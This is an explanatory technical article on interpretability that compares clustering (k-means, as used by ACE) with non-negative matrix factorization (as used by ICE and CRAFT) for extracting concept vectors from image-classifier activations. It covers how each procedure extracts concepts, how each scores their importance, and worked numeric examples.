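# Matrix factorization versus clustering for extracting concepts from network activations

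## What concept extraction does, and the two families of method

Concept extraction is a group of techniques for explaining neural networks. A network turns an input into an answer through several layers of intermediate numbers, and concept extraction searches those numbers for recurring patterns that a person can recognise, such as fur, wheels or snow. Most of the work covered here concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. There are two families of techniques, clustering and matrix factorization. Clustering sorts the intermediate numbers into groups and treats each group as a concept. Matrix factorization writes them as weighted sums of a few shared patterns and treats each pattern as a concept. Neither family needs human labels, and the two can return quite different concepts from the same network. Users therefore need to know which family finds concepts that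 are more distinct from one another and that better keep their meaning on new data.

### Activations, neurons and concept vectors

ResNet50 is a widely used image classifier, and St Bernard is one of the labels it can return. As the network processes a photograph, each layer produces an array of numbers. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues picture this array as a cube in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). Two axes are positions in the image, and the third runs through the layer's channels, the detectors that the layer applies at every position. The numbers along the third axis at one position form an activation. Averaging over all positions gives a single activation for the whole image. Just before ResNet50's output, an activation has 2,048 numbers, so each photograph becomes a point in 2,048-dimensional space.

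Reading such a point one number, or one neuron, at a time works only some of the time. In GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, Olah and colleagues found many neurons that match human ideas such as "floppy ear". They also found "poly-semantic" neurons, which respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Conversely, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) cites several earlier studies in which multiple neurons fire together to represent one concept. A popular explanation for both findings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons and therefore represents them along overlapping directions. If that is right, concept extraction should look for directions in activation space, which will line up with single neurons only by luck.

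*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) compares clustering with factorization on an early layer of a ResNet50 trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It scores each direction by the similarity of the five images that activate it most. Directions from a version of k-means, the standard clustering algorithm, scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 clusters. They also scored higher than directions from the factorization methods tested. This is limited evidence for clustering, because the score agreed with human judgements only in the early layer, and a score based on image similarity may well suit a method that groups similar images.

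*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes the common belief that individual neurons in language models are uninterpretable.

A concept vector is a direction or point in activation space that stands for one concept. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) describes the general idea as finding a vector close to the activations of the concept's examples. Concept vectors are useful because they apply to more than one picture. A heatmap, the more familiar kind of explanation, marks which parts of a single photograph influenced the network's output, but the viewer has to guess what it was about those parts that mattered. With a concept vector for "snow", a user can check any photograph for snow, measure the angle between the snow vector and the one for "white fur", and see how the network's St Bernard score changes as an activation moves along the snow vector.

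Kim and colleagues, who introduced the term "concept activation vector" in 2018, obtained these vectors from examples that people had picked by hand. They trained a linear classifier to separate the examples from random images and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. Automatic extraction needs no hand-picked examples, but it produces a numbered list of vectors without names. A person has to look at the images that score highest on each vector and decide what to call it. Some vectors may be hard to name because, as Olah and colleagues warn, a network can learn visual abstractions for which natural language has no good word.

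### One formula, several constraints

Extraction starts by collecting activations. Running a thousand St Bernard photographs through the network and stacking one activation from each as a row gives the activation matrix A, here with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns. A row can also represent part of an image. ResNet50's last feature map has 7 × 7 positions for a standard input, so keeping every position separate gives 49,000 rows from the same photographs. Other methods cut the photographs into crops or segments first and give each piece its own row.

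Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main extraction methods all solve one problem from this point on:

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖² over U and V, subject to a constraint

The double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries, so the goal is to minimise the total squared error of the approximation A ≈ UVᵀ. V is the dictionary, and each of its k columns is a concept vector with one number per neuron. U is the code, and each of its rows holds k coefficients for how much of each concept vector goes into the corresponding activation. The user chooses k, and the choice of constraint determines the method.

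| Method | Constraint | Code of one activation |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | each row of U has one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere | the label of a single cluster |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | the columns of V are orthogonal and have length 1 | k numbers of either sign |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | no negative entry in U or in V | k amounts, zero or positive |

The table includes a clustering method because k-means is a matrix factorization in which each row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying such a row by Vᵀ selects one column of V, and the error for that row is the squared distance from the activation to that column. Summed over all rows, this error is the quantity that k-means minimises. Bauckhage (2015) wrote out the full derivation in *k-Means Clustering Is Matrix Factorization* because he thought the literature often mentioned the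 result but seldom proved it. Lee and Seung had already described PCA and vector quantization, a close relative of k-means, as factorizations under different constraints in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000). The two families therefore have nearly the same goal and differ mainly in the form they allow a code to take.

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons. Fur produces the activation (4, 0, 2), grass produces (0, 3, 1), and a crop of a dog on a lawn produces their sum, (4, 3, 3). With fur and grass as concept vectors, NMF can give the crop the code (1, 1), which reproduces it exactly. K-means with the same two vectors as cluster centres can only give it (1, 0) or (0, 1). The crop's squared distance is 10 to fur and 20 to grass, so k-means assigns it to fur and its code leaves out the grass. PCA could not return these two vectors because they are not at right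 angles.

K-means and NMF are more closely related than the example suggests. NMF becomes a form of clustering if the columns of U are also required to be orthogonal. Non-negative columns can only be orthogonal if no two of them are non-zero in the same row, so each activation is assigned at most one concept. *Coherent structure identification in turbulent channel flow using Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2020), a fluid dynamics paper, derives k-means in this way. Fel and colleagues state the equivalence with the orthogonality on V instead. That looks like a slip, because it would limit each neuron to at most one concept vector, which groups the neurons but still lets an activation combine several concepts.

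Fel and colleagues also list the sparse autoencoder, in which a small neural network computes U from A under a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients. This is the variant that spread through research on language models, usually with more concept vectors in the dictionary than neurons in the layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a practical reason: older dictionary methods usually run a separate optimisation to find the code of each activation, which does not scale to modern language models.

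### How the algorithms run

K-means begins with k starting centres, often k activations picked at random, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign every activation to the nearest centre. This fixes U.
2. Move every centre to the average of the activations assigned to it. This fixes V.

The second step uses the average because it is the best V for a given U, as Bauckhage shows by setting the derivative of the error to zero. Neither step can raise the error, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the activations into groups, so the procedure stops, though it may do so without reaching the lowest possible error. For example, suppose four activations lie at the corners of a rectangle three units wide and one unit high, and we want two clusters. Starting centres at the midpoints of the left and right sides give a total squared error of 1. Starting centres at the midpoints of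 the top and bottom sides give an error of 9, and the algorithm stays there because every corner is already assigned to its nearest centre and every centre is already the average of its group. The usual remedy is to run k-means from several starts and keep the best result.

NMF also alternates, with different steps. Lee and Seung fill U and V with positive numbers and then repeat two updates, which in the present notation read:

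U ← U × (AV) / (UVᵀV)

V ← V × (AᵀU) / (VUᵀU)

The multiplication by the old value and the division work entry by entry. In the update of U, the numerator measures how well the real activation matches a concept vector, and the denominator measures the same match for the current reconstruction. The ratio exceeds 1 and the coefficient grows if the reconstruction contains too little of a concept, and the coefficient shrinks if it contains too much. No entry can turn negative, because every update multiplies one non-negative number by another.

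For the crop of the dog on the lawn, suppose we hold the two concept vectors fixed and start from the code (1, 0.5), whose grass coefficient is too low. The first update gives about (1.05, 0.86), the second gives about (1.02, 0.96), and further updates approach (1, 1). In a real run, V changes at the same time.

Lee and Seung prove that neither update ever increases the error. They also explain that the updates shouldn't be expected to find the global minimum, because the error is convex in U alone and in V alone, but not in both together. Like k-means, NMF settles into a local optimum that depends on where it started. With multiplicative updates, an entry that starts at exactly zero also stays at zero. Another random start may produce a different list of concepts, which makes it hard to read the output as "the concepts the network uses".

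PCA does not have this problem, because linear algebra gives its solution directly, as the directions in which the activations vary most. The standard procedure, as *ConSim* (2025) describes it, first subtracts the average activation. If every St Bernard photograph contains a dog's head to the same degree, the head then contributes nothing to the variation, and PCA can miss the concept, as Fel and colleagues note.

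With any of these methods, the user can keep V and encode new images with it. PCA does this with a matrix multiplication, K-means finds the nearest centre, and NMF solves a small optimisation problem for the non-negative coefficients that fit best. The K-means and NMF encodings are non-linear, but all three methods reconstruct the activation from the code as a weighted sum. Fel and colleagues suspect that the non-linear step is essential to good concept extraction, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats this conjecture.

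NMF requires data with no negative values. Many image networks meet this requirement because their layers end in a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(x, 0) and so replaces every negative value with zero. Averages of non-negative values are also non-negative, so NMF works on activations averaged over a whole image as well as on those at single positions. K-means centres are averages too, so they stay in the range that the layer can produce. PCA, however, can reconstruct activations with negative entries, which a ReLU cannot output.

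Other kinds of layers can output negative values, so plain NMF does not apply to them. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) handled this in language models by requiring only the coefficients to be non-negative, so the concept vectors can contain negative values. In a later version, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, the resulting vectors steered the output of three families of language model better than sparse autoencoders did.

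### The first factorizations of activations

NMF was an established tool for faces, documents and audio before two groups first applied it to the activations of a neural network in 2018. In March of that year, Olah and colleagues used it to show users what GoogLeNet detects in a picture without presenting tens of thousands of separate neurons. They flattened the cube of activations for one image into a matrix of positions by channels, then used NMF to reduce it to a handful of groups. They computed new groups for each image and said that reusing one image's groups on another would not be effective.

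Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, stacked the positions of many images into one matrix, so that all the images shared the same concept vectors. Each column of U, reshaped to match the images, gave a set of heatmaps that marked the same thing in every picture. In a set of gymnastics photographs, a single concept vector covered most of the gymnast's body. With two, the midsection separated from the limbs; with three, the arms separated from the legs; and the fourth picked out the beam. Some of their image sets had only five pictures. They believed they were the first to propose applying NMF to the activations of a trained network, although the single-image version in Olah and colleagues comes very close.

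They also described each NMF concept vector as the centre of a cluster of activations, so the two families were not clearly separate at first. The distinction became clearer later, when ACE (2019) used k-means centres of image segments as its concepts, and ICE (2021) and CRAFT (2023) used NMF instead.

### What would count as a better dictionary

Suppose a user extracts ten concept vectors for St Bernard and, after looking at the top images for each, labels one "snow" and another "white fur". The two concepts are separable if their examples or directions can be told apart in activation space. Separation fails if both vectors respond to anything white, or if a single vector responds to both snow and collars. The "snow" vector is reusable if it also picks out snow in images outside A, including new St Bernard photographs and photographs of ski slopes, and ideally, after some translation, in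 another network. Otherwise, the label describes only the few images the user has already seen.

Every method minimises the squared error, but that error does not measure all this. Eckart, Young and Mirsky proved that no choice of k concept vectors can reconstruct A with less error than the orthogonal solution, which is PCA without subtracting the average. No experiment is therefore needed to know which method would win a comparison on error. Collins and colleagues nonetheless consider PCA's vectors hard to read, because positive and negative entries cancel when the vectors are added together. Olah and colleagues knew that NMF represents activations less efficiently, but chose it because its groups seemed to them more independent and more meaningful, a judgment based on experience rather than measurement.

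The lowest achievable error never rises as k, the number of concepts, grows, regardless of how good the concepts are. If k-means has as many clusters as there are activations, every activation can be its own centre. The error is then zero, but the dictionary is a copy of the data, with no concept shared between activations.

Even a compact dictionary that fits the activations well may include concepts that have little effect on the network's output. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in a photograph of a St Bernard. A grass vector may be needed to reconstruct the activation but contribute little to the classification. Extraction methods therefore score each concept's importance for the output in a separate step after the factorization.

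A last difficulty comes from the model's assumption that an activation is a sparse sum of parts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that this assumption makes dictionary learning, the general name for factorizations with sparse codes, inevitably split hierarchies. When a network represents a general category and its subtypes together, the best-fitting dictionary may still separate them, and the reconstruction error does not show that this has happened.

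## How ACE, ICE and CRAFT extract concepts, and what differs besides the algorithm

Most comparisons of clustering with factorization involve three published procedures: ACE, which uses k-means, and ICE and CRAFT, which use NMF. All three explain one class at a time. For example, a user gives the procedure a set of St Bernard photographs and gets back a dictionary for that class, with a score for how much each concept matters to the network's answer. Besides the algorithm, the procedures also differ in how they cut up the photographs, how much data they discard and how they measure importance. Any of these differences can change the concepts a user sees.

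### ACE

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how much a concept matters to a network, but a person has to supply examples of the concept first. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017), which introduced TCAV, left automatic concept discovery to future work. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues introduced ACE to do this in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). They wanted concepts that matter for the prediction and whose examples are each meaningful on their own. They also wanted a human viewer to see the examples of a concept as similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts.

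For each class, ACE took 50 training images and cut each one into segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It segmented each image three times, with targets of 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. This gave up to 145 segments per image and 7,250 per class, and each pixel belonged to three segments.

Segments have irregular outlines, but the network only accepts full rectangular images. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore resized each segment to the network's input size, ignoring its proportions, and filled the area around it with a uniform grey of 117.5, which Inception-V3, the classifier they studied, treats as zero. They ran each filled-in segment through the network and recorded its activation at one layer, "mixed_8". This layer was a compromise, because earlier layers are better at matching textures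 and colours and later ones are better at matching objects.

They then ran k-means with 25 clusters on the segments of each class. They had also tried DBSCAN and affinity propagation. Affinity propagation typically returned 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge. They report that k-means gave the best results, but their appendix does not say how they measured this.

K-means has to put every segment somewhere, including meaningless ones, so ACE cleans up afterwards. It keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centre. With 25 clusters that leaves at most 1,000 segments, so if SLIC delivers all 7,250, ACE drops at least 86% of them. It also drops clusters that are too rare. A cluster survives if it meets any one of these conditions:

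- Its segments come from more than half of the images.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the images, and it has more segments than there are images.
- It has more than twice as many segments as there are images.

With 50 images, the two size limits are 50 and 100 segments. No cluster could exceed them after being cut to 40 segments, so the limits must apply to the original k-means clusters. The rules are meant to remove clusters such as one made up of the grass in a single photograph, which is coherent but not very informative about the class.

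The last step computes a TCAV score for each surviving cluster. ACE obtains the concept's direction, v, from a linear classifier as Kim and colleagues did, with the cluster's segments in place of hand-picked examples. The score is the share of the class's images for which the class score would rise if the image's activation moved a tiny step along v:

TCAV score = (number of images with ∇h(a) · v > 0) / (number of images)

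Here a is the activation of an image, h is the part of the network that computes the class score from a, and ∇h(a) is the gradient of h at a. For the basketball class, the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

The direction v depends on which random images the classifier is trained on. In the notes to their *ACE* code, Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues recommend computing it against more than 20 random sets. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a visual tool built on ACE, runs a t-test on the TCAV scores and drops concepts without a reliable influence.

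ACE therefore has two vectors for every concept. The cluster centre determines which segments belong together, and the classifier's direction determines how important they are. In their unifying framework, Fel and colleagues treat the centre as ACE's concept vector, so their measurements of "ACE" are measurements of k-means.

Even after the clean-up, some concepts look like duplicates. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network distinguishes these surfaces or whether they belong in a single "ocean" concept. ACE also produces duplicates across classes, because it runs separately on each class. White wolf and Samoyed, a white dog breed, both yield a "white fur" concept, and Huang and colleagues had to cluster the concepts to group such pairs. ICE and CRAFT have the same problem, since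 they also build a separate dictionary for each class.

### ICE

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, kept ACE's general plan but objected that its explanations are hard to invert. ACE discards most segments and replaces the rest with cluster labels, which makes it difficult to turn the explanation back into a prediction and see how much information was lost.

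ICE runs whole photographs through the network and takes the last feature map. In ResNet50 this has 7 × 7 positions, and each position becomes one row of A. ICE therefore needs no segmentation, grey filling or outlier rules. It uses NMF to factorize the rows from all images of one class. To display a concept, ICE picks the images with the highest average coefficient for it. It then arranges each image's coefficients for that concept back into a 7 × 7 heatmap, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and highlights the area above 0.5.

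The last feature map is a convenient place to work because ResNet50 does only two simple things after it. It averages the activations over all positions and then applies a linear layer. This makes it possible to calculate the weight of each concept exactly. For one image, let aᵢ be the activation at position i, uᵢ its code and eᵢ the part that the factorization fails to reconstruct:

aᵢ = uᵢVᵀ + eᵢ

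Averaging over the positions, which the bars indicate, gives

ā = ūVᵀ + ē

The linear layer multiplies ā by the weights w of the class and adds a constant b, so the class score is

y = āw + b = ū(Vᵀw) + ēw + b

The weight of concept j is vⱼ · w, the dot product of the concept vector with the class weights, and is the entry for that concept in Vᵀw. Zhang and colleagues write these weights as PW because their P is Vᵀ. The weights don't depend on the image, so a unit of snow adds the same amount to the St Bernard score in every photograph, however much snow it contains.

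We can check this with the fur vector (4, 0, 2) and the grass vector (0, 3, 1) from the earlier example. If the St Bernard weights are (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and b = 0, fur has a weight of 2.2 and grass a weight of −0.5. If an image has four positions, two with only fur, one with only grass and one with both, its average code is (0.75, 0.5). Fur contributes 1.65 to the score and grass −0.25, for a total of 1.4. Applying the class weights directly to the average activation, (3, 1.5, 2), also gives 1.4.

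The two numbers agree because the reconstruction in this example is perfect. With real activations, there is a leftover term, ēw, that no concept accounts for. The weights are still exact, but the explanation as a whole is only as good as the reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues found that k-means stays less faithful to the network's predictions than NMF.

At earlier layers, a concept's effect varies from image to image because the layers that follow are non-linear, so ICE uses the average derivative of the class score along the concept vector. Zhang and colleagues took this from TCAV, but the TCAV score only counts how often the effect is positive, whereas an average keeps the size of the effect. Counting would be nearly useless at the last feature map, where the derivative is vⱼ · w for every image and the TCAV score of a concept vector can therefore only be 0 or 1. In the example, fur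 would get 1 and grass 0, and all concepts with a positive weight would tie.

### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) went back to cutting images into pieces. It selects the images that the network classifies as St Bernard, regardless of their true label, because using only correctly classified images can hide the network's biases and mistakes. ACE and ICE select images by their label.

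CRAFT cuts random rectangular crops from these images and enlarges them to the input size. The crops have no blank areas to fill, which avoids the artefacts that Fel, Picard and colleagues attribute to ACE's filling. Crops also suit modern networks, which are commonly trained on them. CRAFT averages each crop's feature map over all positions to get a single row of A. NMF then factorizes A into U and V.

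In the notes to their code, Fel, Picard and colleagues advise using at least 500 images, ten times as many as ACE used. The user has to choose the number of concepts and the size of the crops. The research project DEEL has a maintained version of the code, *CRAFT*, which defaults to 20 concepts and 64-pixel crops.

To encode a new image, CRAFT holds the dictionary V fixed and finds the non-negative code u that fits best, a problem called non-negative least squares. This problem is convex, so two users with the same dictionary get the same reconstruction of the same image.

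Some concepts are hard to understand because the network has already merged several things by the layer under study. For example, a classifier has to group all images of St Bernards before its output, and it may blend fur, snow and collars along the way. CRAFT addresses this with recursion, factorizing again at an earlier layer. For a confusing concept j, it keeps the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for j, runs them through the network up to an earlier layer, and applies NMF to the new activations. The resulting concept vectors represent sub-concepts of j.

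Fel, Picard and colleagues point out that ACE and ICE already perform one round of this. Both methods take a class, which is a group the network forms at its output, and split it at an earlier layer. CRAFT lets the user repeat the step. But the cut-off is relative. If a concept is present in half of the crops, only the strongest fifth of its examples go into the second round, which may miss sub-concepts that appear mainly in weaker examples.

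**Sobol importance.** CRAFT measures importance by disturbing the concepts and watching the output. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept, multiplies the concept's coefficient by it, rebuilds the activation from the altered code and runs the rest of the network. After many repetitions, it calculates the total Sobol index of each concept, a quantity from the statistical field of sensitivity analysis:

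Sⱼ = E[Var(y | all multipliers except mⱼ)] / Var(y)

The numerator is the average variance left in the class score y when only concept j's multiplier, mⱼ, can vary. Dividing it by the total variance gives a share of that total. The index includes interactions, so it also counts effects that concept j has only in combination with other concepts. TCAV relies on derivatives, which can be noisy in a neural network and get noisier further from the output.

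When only a linear layer follows, a concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. For the image with fur and grass, the contributions of 1.65 and −0.25 give indices of about 0.98 for fur and 0.02 for grass. Squaring removes the sign, so the index, unlike ICE's weights, does not show that grass lowers the score.

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested the Sobol and TCAV scores by adding or removing concepts in order of importance. The network's output changed faster when they followed the Sobol ranking, including when the concept vectors came from PCA or other factorizations. The gain comes from the importance score, whichever method supplied the dictionary. Ghorbani and colleagues had noted that ACE could use any other importance score in place of TCAV.

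Sobol indices may not be the best choice at the last layer either. Fel and colleagues proved that the best possible ranking for such tests at that layer orders concepts by their contribution to the class score, uⱼ(vⱼ · w), which ICE already computes for each image. A Sobol ranking can differ from this one when some contributions are negative, because it places a concept that strongly lowers the score above one that weakly raises it.

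ICE gets its heatmaps by rearranging U, but CRAFT can't do this because it averages over positions. It instead has to calculate how each pixel affects a concept's coefficient. The coefficients u are the solution of an optimisation problem, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. The pseudo-inverse of Vᵀ would supply one, but it ignores the requirement that coefficients be non-negative, so CRAFT uses implicit differentiation.

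Fel, Picard and colleagues start from the conditions that every solution must satisfy, which one can write as F(u, a) = 0, where u now also includes the auxiliary variables that enforce the constraint. If the activation a changes slightly, u has to change so that the conditions still hold. The implicit function theorem turns this into a derivative:

∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

When the activations change slightly, a coefficient of zero usually stays at zero, and the positive coefficients change as they would in ordinary least squares using only their concept vectors. This gives the derivative of the coefficients with respect to the activations. Combining it with the network's derivative gives the derivative of each coefficient with respect to the pixels, so any gradient-based heatmap method, such as Grad-CAM, can be applied to a single concept.

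In one of their examples, ResNet50 classifies a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT highlights two concepts, which they interpret as "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in photographs of shovels, and people often wear ski pants when shoveling snow from a driveway.

### Does ICE treat grass at the top and bottom as different concepts?

In the CRAFT paper, Fel, Picard and colleagues mainly criticize ICE for finding "localized" concepts. They say it treats grass at the bottom of an image as a different concept from grass at the top. Fel and colleagues make a milder version of this criticism, calling ICE's concepts localized and CRAFT's location invariant. If this criticism were true, ICE would do badly on both questions of interest here, because its dictionary would be full of duplicates and a concept would lose its meaning whenever an object moved.

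This criticism does not follow from how ICE works, because ICE stacks the activations from all positions in all images as rows of one matrix, A, and no column records where in the image a row came from. Shuffling the rows of A and U in the same way leaves the error ‖A − UVᵀ‖² unchanged, so the best V stays the same. If grass produces the activation (0, 3, 1) at the top of one photograph and at the bottom of another, the same grass vector fits both perfectly.

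The criticism would apply if ICE turned each image's activations into one long row, but it does not. For ResNet50, such a row would have 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries, with separate columns for each position, so grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom would fill different columns.

A weaker form of the objection still holds, because real grass does not produce exactly the same activation everywhere. Each position in the last feature map depends on a large part of the image, so grass under a dog can produce a different activation from grass below the sky. The padding that convolutional layers add around the image also affects positions near the border. If these differences are large and the user asks for many concepts, NMF may reduce the error by using two grass vectors. CRAFT reduces the influence of surroundings, because a crop that contains only grass goes through the network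 without the dog or the sky. But a crop that contains grass and half a dog still gives a mixed activation, and averaging mixes it further.

ICE's codes, unlike its concept vectors, are localized, since each position has its own code. ICE can therefore draw heatmaps easily, and averaging the codes gives the amount of each concept in the whole image. Fel, Picard and colleagues offer no experiment to support the grass example. One could test it by looking for pairs of ICE concepts whose top images show the same thing but whose coefficients are high in different parts of the image.

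### ACE against CRAFT is a comparison of packages

The table lists what changes between the three procedures apart from k-means and NMF.

| | ACE | ICE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of input | segments at three sizes | positions of the last feature map | random rectangular crops |
| Filling of blank areas | uniform grey | none needed | none needed |
| Pooling | one activation per segment; the paper does not mention averaging | none before factorization; codes averaged afterwards | activations averaged over each crop before factorization |
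| Discarded data | all but 40 segments per cluster, and rare clusters | none | none in the first round; crops outside the top 10% in recursion |
| Importance score | TCAV: share of images with a positive effect | exact weight at the last feature map, average derivative elsewhere | total Sobol index |
| Local explanations | none, only for the class | contribution of each concept and heatmaps | importance for a single image and heatmaps |

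The methods also differ in the images and layer they use. ACE used 50 images with the correct label, while CRAFT selects images by the model's prediction, and its code notes specify 500. ACE used the layer mixed_8 in Inception-V3, but the example command in Ghorbani and colleagues' code uses GoogLeNet and the layer "mixed4c", so results for "ACE" may come from different layers.

If people understand a network better with CRAFT than with ACE, the cause could be NMF. It could also be that crops look more natural than shapes on a grey background, that the concepts chosen with the Sobol index were more relevant, or that the heatmaps helped. Leaving out the heatmaps removes only the last of these explanations. A clean test would run k-means on CRAFT's crops, or NMF on ACE's segments, and keep the layer and the importance score the same.

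Two existing comparisons come closer to this. Zhang and colleagues ran k-means, PCA and NMF on the same positions, and Fel and colleagues ran the same three algorithms on the same activations from each of three networks. Zhang and colleagues call their k-means run an ACE baseline, assuming that k-means finds similar concepts in positions and in segments. They did not test this assumption, and there is reason to doubt it. K-means can give each row only one concept, so it suits segments, which are meant to contain one thing each. A position or a crop often contains several things, which suits NMF. Running k-means and NMF on the same rows isolates the effect of the algorithm, but the choice of rows may still favour one of them.

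## What theory says each method can recover

Part of the difference between k-means and NMF follows from the mathematics, without an experiment.

K-means describes activations by location, since each centre is a point in activation space, while NMF describes them by direction. An NMF coefficient can take any non-negative value, so a concept vector represents the whole ray from the origin through it. The vector's length is arbitrary, because doubling the vector and halving its coefficients gives the same reconstruction.

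Adding non-negative multiples of a set of concept vectors produces a region of possible activations. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) calls this region a concept cone. With two concept vectors, the cone is the wedge between two rays. NMF fits a cone with k rays as its edges so that the activations lie inside it or close to it.

The difference matters whenever a concept varies in strength. Suppose grass fills a whole crop and produces the averaged activation (0, 3, 1). If grass fills only half of another crop and the other half produces almost no activation, the average is about (0, 1.5, 0.5). The direction is the same, but the point is half as far from zero. CRAFT averages activations like this, so NMF can describe both crops with one concept vector and two amounts, while k-means has to treat them as different points.

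### Five patches with eyes and mouths

Suppose a layer has two channels, one for eyes and one for mouths, and we collect activations from five image patches:

- (4, 0) and (2, 0) contain only an eye.
- (0, 4) and (0, 2) contain only a mouth.
- (3, 3) contains both.

The squared lengths of the five activations add up to 58. A method that reconstructs every patch as zero would have an error of 58, so the errors below can be compared with that.

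NMF at rank 2 can return the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each patch's code then equals its activation, so the error is zero.

K-means with two clusters must assign the mixed patch to one of them. One best solution groups it with the mouths. The centres are then (3, 0) and (1, 3), and the squared errors are 1 and 1 in the eye cluster and 2, 2 and 4 in the mouth cluster, for a total of 10, or 17% of 58. Grouping the mixed patch with the eyes gives a mirror image with the same error, so the cluster it joins depends on the random start. In the first solution, the "mouth" centre contains a third as much eye as mouth, although no patch has that mix. A user may not notice this with a method that displays the nearest examples, as ACE does, because the two pure mouth patches are nearer to the centre than the mixed patch and would appear first.

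With three clusters, k-means gives the mixed patch its own centre, so "eye and mouth together" becomes a third concept. The centres are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), and the error falls to 4. The third concept may be meaningful to the network, because later layers might respond to a face only when both parts are present. But it would be redundant if those layers just add up the evidence from the eye and the mouth. K-means and NMF don't use the later layers, so they can't determine which is the case.

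Ten concepts that can appear in any combination produce 1,023 non-empty combinations. K-means needs a centre for each combination, while NMF needs only ten concept vectors.

At rank 3, NMF has one more vector than it needs to fit all five patches, so the third can point anywhere in the quadrant without changing the error. If the third is (1, 1), the mixed patch has many exact codes, including (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 2). NMF can therefore represent the combination that k-means found, but doing so doesn't reduce the error. A sparsity penalty would favor (0, 0, 3), which uses only the third vector.

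The two dictionaries also treat new patches differently. A faint patch with both parts, (1, 1), has a squared distance of 5 to the eye centre, 5 to the mouth centre and 8 to the combined centre, so k-means with three clusters labels it as only an eye or only a mouth. NMF at rank 2 gives it the code (1, 1). K-means labels a very strong eye, (8, 0), correctly but reconstructs it as (3, 0), with a squared error of 25. In this example, the NMF concepts keep their meaning on new data better than the clusters do.

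### Learning a dictionary and encoding with it

A user can keep the centres from k-means but replace its encoding with non-negative least squares, which CRAFT uses with its NMF vectors.

With the two centres (3, 0) and (1, 3), the mixed patch (3, 3) is exactly two thirds of the first centre plus one of the second. The two eye patches are exact multiples of the first centre. Only the mouth patches still have errors, of 1.6 and 0.4, because every multiple of (1, 3) includes some eye. The total error drops from 10 to 2.

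| Dictionary | Encoding | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| k-means centres | nearest centre | 10 |
| k-means centres | any amount of one centre | 5.6 |
| k-means centres | any non-negative amounts of both centres | 2 |
| NMF vectors | any non-negative amounts of both vectors | 0 |

In this example, eight of the ten units of error that separate k-means from NMF come from the encoding and two from the dictionary. The proportions would differ with real activations, but most comparisons change both the encoding and the dictionary, so they cannot show how much each contributes. Zhang and colleagues found k-means less faithful to the network than NMF, and attributed this to the k-means codes, which identify only one centre and so carry the least information. Their result does not show that the centres are poor concept vectors.

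Rocchi and colleagues offer a way to compare the dictionaries alone. They call a concept vector from one method recoverable from another method's dictionary if it lies in that dictionary's cone. The NMF vector (0, 1) is not recoverable from the centres (3, 0) and (1, 3), which explains the remaining error of 2. It is recoverable from the centres (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), which reconstruct all five patches exactly with non-negative least squares.

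Recoverability is a lenient test, however, because the cone of the individual neurons contains every non-negative activation. Any concept vector that NMF can return is thus recoverable from the neurons, even if the neurons are hard to interpret. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also ask whether a few vectors are enough to rebuild the concept.

### When a factorization becomes a clustering

With orthogonal columns in the code U, NMF assigns each activation to at most one concept and so becomes a form of clustering. The squared error then splits into one sum per group:

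‖A − UVᵀ‖² = Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − uᵢⱼvⱼ‖²

Here the inner sum runs over the activations i in group j. The k-means error has the same form, except that every uᵢⱼ equals 1. Orthogonality therefore doesn't fix how much of the concept each activation contains.

Fel and colleagues cite a 2005 conference paper by Ding, He and Simon for the equivalence with k-means. The longer version, *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2008), proves that NMF with an orthogonal code is identical to k-means. The proof scales every activation so that its entries sum to 1, and it also requires each row of the code to sum to 1. A row with only one positive entry must then contain a 1, which gives k-means. The condition on the code follows from the scaling if the factorization is exact and the concept vectors also sum to 1, but it is an extra restriction if the factorization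 is only approximate.

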